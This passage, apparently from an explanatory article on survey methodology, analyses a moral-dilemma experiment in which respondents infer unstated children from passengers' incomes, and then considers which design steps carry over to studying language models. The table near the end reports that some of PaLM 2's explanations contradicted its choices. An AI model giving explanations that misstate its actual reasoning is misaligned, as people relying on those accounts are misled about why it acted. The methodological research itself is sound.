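2. the two incomes instead of the job titles
3. the two incomes, plus a sentence saying that both passengers are healthy and neither has children
4. two cleaners on the same pay who each bought a ticket in the same lottery, in which one won $5 million and the other won nothing

After choosing, respondents say what they believed about each passenger and whether they thought the one left behind would die. They also answer a recall question to show whether they noticed the incomes or the lottery. The AMCE in this table is the effect of being the poorer passenger rather than the richer one.

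| Version | Thought only the poorer passenger had children | Thought only the richer one did | AMCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job titles | 35% | 10% | 0.40 |
| Incomes | 30% | 10% | 0.34 |
| Incomes, no children | 3% | 2% | 0.20 |
| Lottery | 12% | 11% | 0.30 |

Stating the incomes fixed the misunderstanding about junior executives, but respondents still imagined children. Preventing this reduced the AMCE from 0.34 to 0.20. With 1,000 people per version, the drop is about 3.3 times its standard error. With 200, it would be only 1.5 times, so she could not have ruled out chance.

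Next, she divides the respondents who read only the incomes according to what they believed.

| Belief about children | Share of respondents | Spared the poorer passenger | AMCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the poorer passenger has children | 30% | 90% | 0.80 |
| No difference | 60% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Only the richer passenger has children | 10% | 40% | −0.20 |

The weighted average is 0.34, as it should be. Among people who saw no difference, the AMCE is 0.20, the same as in the version that ruled out children. This agreement supports the breakdown by belief, which is weak evidence on its own because some respondents may have chosen the poorer passenger first and imagined the children afterwards to justify it. If everyone who imagined children had done so, ruling out children would have left the AMCE near 0.34.

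The lottery balanced beliefs about children but produced a higher AMCE than the version in which neither passenger had children. Perhaps some respondents felt that the winner had already had enough luck, a reaction to windfalls that the researcher did not set out to measure. She can report an AMCE of 0.20 for income when neither passenger has children. She still has to ask people why they chose as they did to learn whether it reflects concern for the poor or dislike of the rich.

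### Which steps carry over to language models?

Most of these steps are easier with a language model, because a new conversation can start with no memory of the last one. A researcher can therefore run a placebo test on a single model by giving it each version many times and comparing its answers about children or health.

| Step | Evidence from the model studies discussed earlier |
|---|---|
| Rewording a scenario and changing the order of options | Tested: Jin and colleagues and Madur compared paraphrases, and several studies used both orders |
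| Telling the model to ignore irrelevant context | Tested: it did not consistently help in Shaw and colleagues' study, and two models became more sensitive |
| Asking for an explanation | Tested: some of PaLM 2's explanations contradicted its choices |
| Asking what a label implies | Partly tested: Trhlik and colleagues asked for facts about countries, but not about people in a dilemma |
| Placebo questions about a dilemma | Not tested |
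| Adding a detail to block one inference | Not tested |
| Letting a chance event decide the attribute | Not tested |

Instructing respondents to ignore irrelevant context failed, as did instructing them to think abstractly. Neither instruction removes the reason for the inference it is meant to stop. Adding a detail or a chance event removes that reason, so these are the most promising designs to try next on models.

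Such a test would need a recall question. The trolley problem probably appears many times in a model's training data, so the model may give its usual answer without using the new sentence. If stating that both people are equally healthy doesn't change the model's answer, the researcher can check whether it ignored the sentence by asking how healthy each person is, and by running another version in which one of them has only a week to live.
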